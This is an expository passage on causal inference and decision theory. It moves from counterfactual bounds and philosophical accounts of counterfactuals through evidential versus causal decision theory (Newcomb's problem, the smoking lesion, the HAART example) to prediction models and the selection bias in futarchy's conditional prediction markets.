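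A patient who survived after treatment would have lived without it under the no-effect model, but died without it under the mixed-effect model. If a patient died after treatment, the treatment killed him under the mixed-effect model but not under the no-effect model, so a claim for damages could depend on which model is right. The trial can't settle this, even though it measured the treatment's average effect perfectly. By the causal hierarchy theorem, almost every causal model has a rival that predicts the same experimental results but differs on what would have happened in particular cases.

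Repeating the treatment on a surviving patient, say for a later bout of the same illness, shows what would have happened the first time only if U had the same value on both occasions, which is a further assumption about the mechanism.

### How far a trial narrows the answer

The usual recourse is to calculate bounds, as with the herbal tonic. Let p₁ be the survival rate with the treatment and p₀ the rate without it. Every patient belongs to one of four groups: those who survive either way, those who die either way, those the treatment saves and those it kills. The saved all survive with the treatment and all die without it, so their share cannot be more than p₁ or more than 1 − p₀. It also has to be at least as large as the difference between the two survival rates:

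max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Statisticians call this share the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. When both survival rates are 0.5, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Since half of treated patients survive, the chance that a particular treated survivor would have died without the treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds are much narrower when the effect is large. If 90% survive with the treatment and 10% without it, the treatment saves between 80% and 90% of patients, and the chance that it saved a given treated survivor is at least 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

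Maringgele imagines an educational programme with an average effect of about zero, for which the bounds show that between 12% and 23% of students benefited. A trial's two averages could not establish the lower figure alone, but combining them with records of students' own choices and results might. Suppose half of students pass in each arm of a trial, while 62% pass when they decide for themselves whether to join. At least 12% of students must then pass under their own choice but would have failed without the programme, so they joined and it helped them. Because the average effect is zero, the programme must also harm as many students as it helps.

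We can now put bounds on the chance that the woman who found work would have found it without the programme. Among motivated people, 70% find work with the programme and 60% without it, so between 30% and 60% would find work either way. For the others, with rates of 40% and 30%, the range is 0 to 30%. Weighting these ranges by the mix of participants gives 24% to 54%, and dividing by the 64% of participants who found work gives a chance of between 38% and 84%. If we also assume that the programme never prevents anyone from finding work, the chance is 84%.

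### Closeness and backtracking

Philosophers have also asked what makes any counterfactual true, whether or not someone has a model. Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with a match that nobody struck. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that the match was dry and the room had oxygen. But the match did not light, and if we hold that fact fixed too, the sentence is false. So we need some way to decide which facts to hold fixed.

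Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed an answer based on *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might have been. Some worlds are closer to ours than others. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the closest worlds where A does. Stalnaker assumed one such world is always closest, while Lewis allowed ties.

Closeness cannot simply be similarity in the everyday sense. Kit Fine pointed out that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which he presses it and a fault stops the missiles is much more like ours than one in which the holocaust happens. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching the actual facts perfectly over as much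 of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

On this ranking, the closest world is exactly like ours until just before Nixon presses the button. A few extra neurons then fire in his brain, in a small violation of the laws of nature. Everything afterward follows those laws, and the missiles fly. Stopping the signal would take another small violation but would not restore a perfect match with our world, because his fingerprints and memories would remain. Removing every trace would take a very large violation.

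The ranking is meant to rule out *backtracking*, which is reasoning from a changed effect to a changed cause. In an example Lewis borrows, two friends, Jim and Jack, quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would gladly help. Lewis accepts the second argument as legitimate in some conversations, but normally we hold the quarrel fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride.

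Philosophers dispute whether the ranking has this result. The result depends on events leaving so many traces that restoring the actual future is harder than preserving the actual past. Adam Elga argues in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's analysis does not yield the asymmetry between past and future for many ordinary irreversible processes.

### Cutting the arrow instead

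The interventionist account rules out backtracking by construction. Here is a graph for Jim and Jack:

quarrel → request, quarrel → help, request → help

Setting the request to "yes" deletes the arrow from the quarrel to the request, so the quarrel stays as it was and Jack refuses. Someone who backtracks keeps that arrow, treats the request as evidence that there was no quarrel, and concludes that Jack would help. A predictive model fitted to the friends' history would give the same answer, because Jim has only ever asked for help when they were on good terms. If Jim relied on that prediction and asked today, it would be wrong.

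Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* proves that the two accounts are compatible for causal models without loops. For each setting of the noise, an intervention determines exactly one world, which serves as Stalnaker's closest world. The probabilities after an intervention come from what Lewis called *imaging*, which moves each world's probability to the closest world in which X has the new value. Ordinary conditioning instead discards the worlds where X has another value and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

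Suppose Jim and Jack have quarrelled on 30% of days, and on those days Jim asks for nothing. On the other 70%, Jim asks for help and Jack gives it. Conditioning on a request discards the days with a quarrel, so Jack is certain to help. Imaging instead moves the 30% probability of those days to a world where they have quarrelled, Jim asks anyway and Jack refuses. If somebody makes Jim ask on a random day, the chance that Jack helps is therefore 70%.

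The closeness account covers more sentences than most interventionist accounts, which handle only simple suppositions, such as variable settings joined by "and". Lewis wanted to allow for suppositions such as "If gravity went by the inverse cube of distance", which do not correspond to setting a variable in an ordinary causal model.

But a causal graph can settle cases that similarity leaves unclear. In Sidney Morgenbesser's example, you decline to bet heads on a coin toss. The coin lands heads, and a friend says you would have won. This seems true, even though the coin landed after you declined. Lewis admitted that he did not know why such later facts sometimes count. In a causal graph, changing your bet leaves the result the same because no arrow runs from the bet to the toss. If the person tossing the coin chose which hand to use based on your bet, there would be such an arrow, and your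 friend could no longer be sure you would have won.

### Does the argument go round in a circle?

The claim that counterfactuals depend on causal links seems to conflict with Lewis's theory of causation. In a 1973 paper, reprinted in Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993), Lewis defined causes in terms of counterfactuals. On his account, one event causally depends on another if it would not have occurred without the other, and a chain of such dependences connects a cause to its effect. Together, the two views seem circular, because we would need causes to evaluate counterfactuals and counterfactuals to define causes.

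Lewis avoids the circle because his ranking of worlds uses only laws and particular facts. In the same anthology, Paul Horwich objects that nobody would find the ranking plausible except as a way to get the right counterfactuals, and that it relies on physics unknown to most people who have used counterfactuals. He prefers to analyse counterfactuals in terms of causation. Maudlin (2004) denies that any analysis of causation in terms of counterfactual dependence can work. Structural equations do not settle the dispute, because critics ask whether we can understand an equation such as Y = X xor U except as a claim about what Y would be if X were different.

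Someone making a decision does not need to know whether causes are defined by counterfactuals or counterfactuals by causes. The health service's table fits models in which the tonic helps, does nothing or does harm, so the service lacks the same information about the tonic's effect under either definition. The circularity is a problem for a theory meant to reduce one concept to something else, but the argument about decisions does not involve such a reduction.

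A decision depends on what would happen otherwise, and knowing what causes what does not always settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who both take aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second holds fire on seeing her pull the trigger. Her shot caused the death, but he would have died without it. If she is deciding whether to spare him, she needs to know both that her bullet would kill him and that her shot would keep her colleague from firing.

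### Counterfactuals that are not causal

Jaegwon Kim raised a different objection to Lewis, that many true counterfactuals do not describe cause and effect. If yesterday had not been Monday, today would not be Tuesday. If Kim had not written "r" twice in succession, he would not have written "Larry". If his sister had not given birth, he would not have become an uncle at that moment, but the birth did not cause him to become one in the way it might have caused him to buy a present.

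His best-known case, from *Noncausal Connections* (1974), is the death of Socrates. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow. If he had not died then, she would not have become a widow then. A widow is a woman whose husband has died, so given that they were married, his death was enough to make her one. No process had to travel from the prison to her house.

The usual reply is to restrict the theory to distinct events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two events are distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other and neither implies the other. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* includes this restriction in the central thesis of counterfactual theories, that counterfactual dependence between wholly distinct events is sufficient for causation. Writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", and Xanthippe's becoming a widow implies that her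 husband died, so neither case is a counterexample. The restriction also makes sense for causal graphs, because an arrow from Socrates' death to Xanthippe's widowhood would suggest that someone could intervene on her widowhood after he died without changing his death, which is impossible.

These cases limit what we can claim about decisions. A friend who wants to keep Xanthippe from becoming a widow needs causal knowledge to work out whether bribing the guards would keep Socrates alive, but he needs only the meaning of "widow" to know that she would not then be one. Some choices rely almost entirely on non-causal knowledge. Someone who signs a contract to be bound by it relies on a legal rule, and signing doesn't cause the obligation in the way it causes ink to appear on the page.

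To work out what an act would do to an outcome distinct from the act itself, while keeping fixed whatever the act does not affect, we have to know or assume something about what the act affects. We rarely need to know what would have happened in a particular past case. A doctor who knows nothing about U can expect her next patient to have a 50% chance of survival with or without the treatment, under both the no-effect and the mixed-effect model. The difference between the models matters if she is considering paying for research into a test for U. Under the mixed-effect model, the test would let her save every patient by treating only those with U=0, while under the no-effect model it would not change who survives.

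## Whether a rational choice needs causal beliefs

The first premise of the argument about the herbal tonic is that choosing between options means comparing the results of interventions. *Evidential decision theory* conflicts with this premise. In this theory, the value of an act is how good an outcome one would expect on learning that one will do it, so the formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities and does not mention causes. In *causal decision theory*, the value of an act depends on what doing it would bring about. If the evidential theory is correct, it may be possible to choose rationally without beliefs about causes.

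### The two formulas

Both theories multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Let U(A, S) be the value of doing act A when the world is in state S. Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of the evidential theory, weights each state by its probability given the act:

Evidential value of A = Σ P(S|A) · U(A, S)

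*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, applies this to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead. Failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she has had fun. Studying has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has a value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

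Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing an act asks what would happen if she did it. Their formula uses the probability of that counterfactual:

Causal value of A = Σ P(if I did A, S would hold) · U(A, S)

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms reach a similar result by listing hypotheses about what the agent's options would bring about. If K is one of these hypotheses and V(A, K) is the expected value of A when K is true, then

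Causal value of A = Σ P(K) · V(A, K)

The weight P(K) is the same for every act, so an act is not rated higher for being evidence that a favourable hypothesis is true. When the causal graph is known, using P(S|do(A)) has the same effect. For the student, these formulas give the same result as Jeffrey's if her chance of passing varies with her choice only because studying helps.

Schwarz gives several reasons to prefer the evidential theory. Probability has agreed rules, whereas philosophers dispute what a cause is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy. Jeffrey's theory also measures the desirability of an act the same way it measures the desirability of any other fact. A causal decision theorist therefore has to accept that a rational person sometimes chooses the less desirable of two acts. David Papineau, whom Reuben Stern quotes in *The Chances of Choices*,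 thinks the evidential rule needs no further justification, since everybody wants to be likely to get what they want.

### The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem

The case for the causal theory rests on examples in which an act is a sign of something it does not cause. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a genetic condition made people both want to smoke and develop cancer, and that smoking itself was harmless. Philosophers call a version of this story the *smoking lesion*. In Schwarz's version, someone who believes it puts her chance of cancer at 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer costs her 10. The evidential values are:

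Smoking: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

Not smoking: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

The evidential theory appears to recommend that she give up smoking, which she enjoys and believes to be harmless. But her choice can't change whether she has the lesion. If c is her chance of cancer, smoking is worth 1 − 10c and not smoking is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is. Lewis accused the evidential theory of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

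*Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, makes the conflict sharper. You can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. The evidential expectations are:

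One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

But the money is already in the closed box or it isn't. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Under the causal theory, the rational choice is therefore to take both.

People who favour taking only one box point out that those who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars. Schwarz gives the causal theorist's reply that people who fly business class are richer on average than people who fly economy, but buying the ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Most one-boxers had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while most two-boxers had a choice between nothing and $1,000. A friend who could see into the closed box would advise you to take both boxes, whatever she saw.

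Skyrms noticed that an evidentialist would pay to avoid seeing what is in the closed box. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor has probably foreseen that, so she can expect only $11,000. If she pays $100,000 to keep the box closed and then takes only that box, she can expect $890,000.

The causal theory also has awkward results. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past has determined her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Suppose she is certain that the past determines everything she does. The causal theory recommends Bet 1, because she can't change the past and Bet 1 has the better result whether the proposition is true or false. But she is certain to lose $1 if she takes Bet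 1, since the proposition is then false, and certain to win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

Philosophers have disagreed about such cases for more than fifty years. In most everyday decisions, though, the right choice is not in dispute once the causal facts are known. For those decisions, we can ask whether an evidentialist can make the right choice without knowing them.

### Should the doctor withhold the drug?

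Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist who studies causal inference, posed this question to evidentialists using a medical example. HIV patients who receive a drug combination called HAART die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to sicker patients. Someone who took her probabilities directly from patient records would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

Shpitser also gave a harder version. A trial assigns HAART at random when patients enter. Some time later, doctors measure each patient's vital signs and use them to decide who gets HAART from then on. Suppose that half of patients get HAART at the start, and that doctors later give it to 10% of those with good vital signs and 90% of those with poor ones. These figures complete the example:

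| Vital signs at the check-up | Share of patients treated at the start | Share of patients not treated at the start | Die if treated after the check-up | Die if not treated after the check-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Poor | 20% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In the records, 29% of patients who got HAART at both stages die, compared with 17% of those who never got it. But HAART helps at each stage. If doctors choose the later treatment on the basis of vital signs alone, the result of a treatment plan is

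P(death|do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ P(w|a₀) · P(death|a₀, w, a₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are the earlier and later treatments and the sum runs over the vital signs w. The death rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 12% if everyone gets HAART at both stages, and 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 40% if nobody gets it at either.

Simple back-door adjustment for vital signs would give 19% and 30%, which understates the benefit. Vital signs confound the effect of the later treatment but mediate the effect of the earlier one, so the analyst has to handle them differently at the two stages.

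The same records fit a different story. Perhaps the later treatment does nothing, and doctors withhold it from patients who look close to death in ways the recorded vital signs don't show. A patient who got HAART at the start would then have a 16% chance of dying with or without the later treatment. In the original story, that chance is 12% with it and 20% without it. If the drugs have serious side effects, the choice could depend on which story is true.

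Shpitser asked for a rule that gets such cases right using only probabilities, without causal vocabulary.

### Evidentialist replies

Ellery Eells's *tickle defence* is a reply to the smoking lesion problem. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, so someone who feels the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Once she takes the craving into account, her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, so the evidential theory also recommends smoking. Vassend (2022) explains in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the craving lies on the causal path from the lesion to smoking, so holding it fixed has the same effect as adjusting for the lesion.

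The defence fails if people can't detect the relevant motive, or if the act is evidence of something beyond the motive. Stern mentions a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor considers both your inclination and whether you will follow through on it, so your choice remains evidence about what is in the box even after you have noticed your inclination.

The defence solves only part of the HIV doctor's problem. She knows why she is considering HAART, so she learns nothing new about how ill her patient is by deciding to prescribe it. But she also has to estimate how likely he is to die if she treats him, and she can't work that out from her own motives. Other doctors treated the patients in the records for motives of their own, which they may not have written down.

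Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, extends the idea from cravings to every input to the decision. These inputs, Z, include everything the agent has observed and the procedure she uses to turn observations into a choice. Every arrow into her choice X comes from Z, so holding Z fixed blocks every back-door path from X to the outcome Y:

P(Y|X=x, Z=z) = P(Y|do(X=x), Z=z)

An evidentialist whose beliefs satisfy the independences implied by a causal graph will therefore make the same choices as a causal theorist with that graph. Christiano thinks those independences are all that matters about causation for decisions.

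The two theories can still lead to different choices when people reason alike. Suppose the police question you and your accomplice separately. If both of you confess, you each get five years in prison, and if both stay silent, you each get one. If only one confesses, that person goes free and the other gets eight years. You are 80% confident that she will do whatever you do. Your expected sentence is 0.8 × 5 = 4 years if you confess and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years if you stay silent, so the evidential theory recommends silence. The causal theory recommends confessing, because that shortens your sentence whatever she does. Christiano accepts this difference and treats such correlations as relevant to the choice.

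Critics of his argument point out that people can't observe everything that influences their decisions. Another difficulty is that if Z completely determines the choice, an agent who knows Z gives the other options a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on those options are undefined. One way around this is to suppose that she has a tiny chance of picking each option at random, and let that chance shrink towards zero.

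Shpitser's objection is that independences don't reveal the direction of causation, since a → b → c and a ← b ← c imply the same ones. Christiano replies that adding the agent's decision to the graph breaks the tie:

decision → a → b → c

decision → a ← b ← c

Her decision is evidence about c in the upper graph but not in the lower one, where a is a collider. This answers the objection for an agent who already knows how her decisions relate to c. But she can't learn that relation from records of a, b and c alone. She has to experiment by trying different decisions and seeing what follows, or assume that one of the graphs is right.

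Another reply to Shpitser is that the records show how often patients died when some other doctor prescribed HAART, not what happens when this doctor does. Under the evidential theory, her decision depends on how likely this patient is to die given that she prescribes it, and she doesn't have to assume that this probability equals the rate in the records. *From algorithms to action* makes a similar point about medical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chances on the assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions. The same distinction matters for markets that price outcomes given a decision.

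On this view, the doctor should consider the ways the records could have come about, judge how likely each is given the data, work out what each implies for her patient, and average the results. If she is sure that doctors relied only on vital signs, she will get 12% and 40%, and prescribe the drug.

### Causal beliefs inside the probabilities

This last reply successfully defends the evidential theory against the charge that it would recommend withholding HAART. Shpitser responds that anyone who calculates her probabilities this way has in effect adopted causal decision theory. That is too strong, because an evidential theorist can reason causally about HAART and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. But on this reply, she still needs causal assumptions to get her probabilities from the records.

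The health service with the herbal tonic is in the same position. If an evidentialist runs it and learns that it will give everyone the tonic, what she should expect still depends on which of the four causal models is right. The service's decision isn't a sign of anyone's health, so under each model her expectation matches the result of the intervention.

The argument about the tonic therefore doesn't require causal decision theory. Its first premise can be weakened to say that choosing between options means comparing what to expect from each, given that one chooses it oneself. Records of other people's choices don't settle that comparison either. Even *Everything Is Prediction*, which treats prediction as the basic notion in statistics, accepts that P(y|do(x)) can't be inferred from P(y|x), however accurate the predictions, without assumptions of another kind.

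An evidentialist can still say that causal beliefs are only one way to get the right conditional probabilities. Someone with long experience of her own choices might know what usually follows each of them without knowing why. This is fair for familiar, repeated decisions, although such a person has in effect been running experiments. It is less helpful to a health service that has never given everyone the tonic.

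Vassend objects that if both sides may justify their probabilities however they like, the theories no longer differ. He argues that a theory of choice should also capture why an act is best. In his example, a computer usually works but sometimes freezes, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. It seems clear that leaving the computer alone won't affect how well it works and that tinkering will make it worse.

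On the evidential theory, these two claims can't both be true. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working if she leaves it alone and a 50% chance if she tinkers, and that she is 80% likely to leave it alone. Its overall chance of working is then 82%, so learning that she will leave it alone raises the chance to 90%. The evidential theory still ranks the options correctly, but if "makes no difference" means leaving a probability unchanged, it can't express that leaving the computer alone makes no difference.

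### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Clark Glymour and Chris Meek propose a way to reconcile the theories. They argue that both sides can use Jeffrey's formula but differ over whether a choice is an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, your character affects both the prediction and what you do. An intervention to take one box would break the causal link from your character to your act, so your act would be no evidence about the prediction. The million dollars would then be equally likely whichever option you chose, and Jeffrey's formula would favour taking both boxes by $1,000.

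Schwarz raises several problems for this proposal in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*. An intervention in this sense requires a cause of your act that is independent of your character, and there may be no such cause. Perhaps your character fully determines your choice, and the predictor sometimes makes mistakes only because she can't observe all of your character. You would still have a decision to make, as would a robot whose program determines everything it does. Alternatively, the independent cause might be random electrical activity in your muscles. This would count as an intervention in the technical sense, but you wouldn't control it.

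Stern identifies a problem that remains even if every choice is an intervention. Causally unconnected events can still be evidence for each other when we are unsure of their probabilities. In his example, one forecaster puts the chance of rain in New Orleans at 80% and the chance of bad air in Shanghai also at 80%, while a second puts each at 40%. Both treat the two events as independent, and you trust them equally, so you think bad air has a 60% chance. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as credible as the second, and your estimate for Shanghai should rise to 67%.

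In Schwarz's example, a woman considers two hypotheses equally likely. According to one, her chance of intervening to smoke and her chance of cancer are both 90%, and according to the other, they are both 10%. Smoking doesn't affect cancer on either hypothesis. Her probability of cancer is 50%, but conditional on intervening to smoke it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Jeffrey's formula would therefore count the higher probability as a reason not to smoke, even though she is certain that smoking doesn't cause cancer and treats her choice as an intervention.

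Knowledge of the future can have a similar effect. In another of Stern's examples, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a much more dangerous genetic condition. Birth weight is a collider, so once she knows that it will be low, smoking is evidence against the genetic condition. Jeffrey's formula therefore gives her a reason to start smoking, although smoking can't change her baby's genes.

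Stern's earlier solution to the problem of uncertain probabilities applies Jeffrey's formula separately within each causal hypothesis, as Lewis did. The hypotheses in the smoking example then keep their equal weights whatever the woman does, and her probability of cancer stays at 50%. Schwarz argues that this makes interventions unnecessary. In Newcomb's problem, we can treat "the money is there" and "the box is empty" as separate hypotheses. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under each hypothesis, whether or not the choice is an intervention. The result is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms.

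Stern has since explored another solution, in which a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance beforehand. Intervening to smoke would then have a 50% chance under both hypotheses, so her choice would not be evidence for either. But this view of choice is demanding, because people usually come to decisions with habits and characters that make some options more likely than others. Stern leaves open whether we should accept it.

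Unless we do, Glymour and Meek's proposal doesn't remove the disagreement about how to choose. Both sides could agree on every causal fact and still disagree about whether an act's being evidence for a good hypothesis is a reason to do it.

### Decisions for which prediction is enough

Some decisions seem to require only a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought. Both care about rain, but only the second needs to know whether the dance would cause it.

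Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. A small change in the decision changes the payoff by

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision for a given outcome. We have to predict Y to know its size, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. Umbrellas don't affect rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0 and only the prediction problem remains. The rain dance has no direct benefit in this example, so ∂π/∂X₀ = 0 and the dance's value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

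Their main application is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Surgery is painful and recovery takes months, so it benefits only patients who live long enough. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on 65,395 operations to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards, and tested it on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth that the model rated most at risk. In a simulation, giving those patients' operations to eligible people at average risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year.

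Even here, the decision relies on causal beliefs. The payoff function includes our knowledge that surgery relieves pain, just as the umbrella's payoff includes our knowledge that umbrellas keep people dry. Setting ∂Y/∂X₀ to zero is also a causal assumption. The researchers left out deaths in the first month partly because the surgery might have caused them. A pure prediction problem removes only the need to estimate a causal effect we don't already know.

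Treating a decision as a prediction problem can do harm if the act affects the outcome. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. These patients have slow-growing tumours, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

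Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy, while 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long with it and 20% without it. When everyone received radiotherapy, the two groups' survival rates were 70% and 50%. Under the new policy they are 70% and 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the centre is withholding radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

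Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in the setting they study, if a model's predicted probabilities match the survival rates both before and after doctors start using it, its use hasn't changed those rates. To decide who should get radiotherapy, the centre needs to know how much the treatment improves survival for each kind of tumour. It can't learn this from records of a time when every patient received radiotherapy, because they include no untreated patients for comparison.

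## Bets that pay only if a decision is taken

The cancer centre could not learn what radiotherapy does from records in which every patient received it. An organisation without useful records could instead ask people to bet on what would follow from each option. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price estimates the event's probability. A *conditional prediction market* works the same way, except that everyone gets their money back unless some condition holds.

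The blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives the example of a treaty to reduce carbon emissions. One trader stakes $9 that emissions will rise over the next ten years, and another stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty never becomes law, both take back their stakes. If the market settles at these odds, traders put the chance that emissions will rise, given the treaty, at 90%.

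The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use such markets to choose between options, and he later called government by this method *futarchy*. Citizens would vote on how to measure national welfare. Traders would bet on what that measure will be if the government adopts a policy and what it will be if it doesn't. The government would then choose the option with the higher price. A company could also decide whether to fire its chief executive by comparing bets on its share price if she is fired and if she stays.

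Ordinary contracts can also be used to estimate the chance of an outcome given a decision. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* (2002) uses the example of moving troops. If "troops move and war follows" trades at 6 cents and "troops move" trades at 20 cents, the chance of war given that troops move is 6/20, or 30%.

### Why the price can differ from the effect

Suppose a contract pays Y dollars if an organisation chooses a certain option, and otherwise returns the purchase price m. A trader breaks even when

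m = P(chosen) · E[Y|chosen] + P(not chosen) · m

where E[Y|chosen] is the average of Y in the cases where the organisation chooses the option. Solving for m gives m = E[Y|chosen]. The trader can ignore how the option would turn out in all other cases, because she would get her money back. But someone deciding whether to choose it needs E[Y|do(choose)], which averages over every case.

In Scott Alexander's election example in *Mantic Monday* (2026), the country may strike oil before the vote, which would please voters and help the party in power.

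| | Probability | GDP gain if the challenger wins | GDP gain if the ruling party wins | Ruling party's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

The challenger is better for the economy by 3 percentage points with or without oil. But a ruling-party victory makes it more likely that the country has struck oil, so contracts conditional on that victory trade at 3.9%, against 5.3% for the challenger, a gap of only 1.4 points. If oil added 10 points to GDP instead of 5, the ruling party's contracts would trade higher, and voters who followed the prices would elect the worse candidate.

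Oil is a confounder here, like motivation in the job-training programme. Betting on an outcome that comes long after the decision rules out the outcome as a cause of the decision, but it doesn't remove confounders. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has just bought a company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive. If he fires her, the rumours are probably true, and he may go on to wreck the company out of spite. Its shares could therefore trade lower given her dismissal even if she is terrible at her job.

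An organisation could promise to follow the prices, so that neither voters nor billionaires affect the choice. Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that this is still not enough. Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. If somebody will first scan the coin and call off the bet unless heads has at least a 50% chance, the contract is worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund if the coin is the 20% one. Other traders can partly replace the scan. If they discover that the coin is the 20% one, they will sell, the price will fall, and the organisation will call off the bet.

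Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can solve this problem if the market refunds all bets when the final price is below a fixed threshold. Two traders might agree on how likely the price is to reach the threshold and on what the coin will do if the price reaches it, but disagree on what the coin would do otherwise. Every contract would then have the same expected value for both of them, so their bids couldn't reveal the disagreement.

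### The coin experiment

In 2025, Bolton Bailey tested one of Dynomight's thought experiments on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. Bailey then flips the coin whose contract has the higher price, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

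Before the reveal, traders bid coin B up to 90 cents, as the site's newsletter reported in *Experiments with Futarchy*. To see why, let M be the price at which a buyer of coin B breaks even, and let q be the chance that the market refunds her if coin B always lands tails. Suppose that Bailey is certain to flip coin B if it always lands heads. Then

M = 0.59 · 1 + 0.41 · q · M

M = 0.59/(1 − 0.41q)

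If she can never get a refund, coin B is worth 59 cents. If she is sure to get one whenever it is a tails coin, it is worth $1, because she can't lose. Coin B is worth more than coin A even if q, the chance of a refund when it is a tails coin, is only about 4%. A price of 90 cents implies a q of 84%. Traders may have paid less than $1 because they doubted that the price would fall in time for a refund, or because they wanted a return for tying up their play money.

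By closing time the prices were no longer misleading, because everyone knew what coin B was. Waiting for the reveal was also a good policy. It gave a 59% chance of flipping a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of flipping coin A instead, for an overall 84% chance of heads. Flipping coin B immediately, on the assumption that its earlier price was its chance of landing heads, would have been a mistake.

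Dynomight therefore suggested a version in which the bias lasts until closing. Each day, someone draws a random number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once, and on a 2, everyone learns whether coin B is the heads kind. The two events are equally likely to come first, so q is 1/2 and coin B is worth 74 cents until one of them happens. If the market closes before the reveal, Bailey's rule would select coin B, although coin A is slightly better. The error can be much larger than one percentage point. Under the same rules, a trick coin with only a 45% chance of being the heads kind would be worth 62 cents, which is still more than coin A.

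### Price, then information, then decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices are badly biased in both versions. He calls the problem *decision selection bias* and says it requires three steps in order: traders set a price, new information may appear, and someone then makes a decision that depends on that information. He advises avoiding this sequence by holding the market just before the decision.

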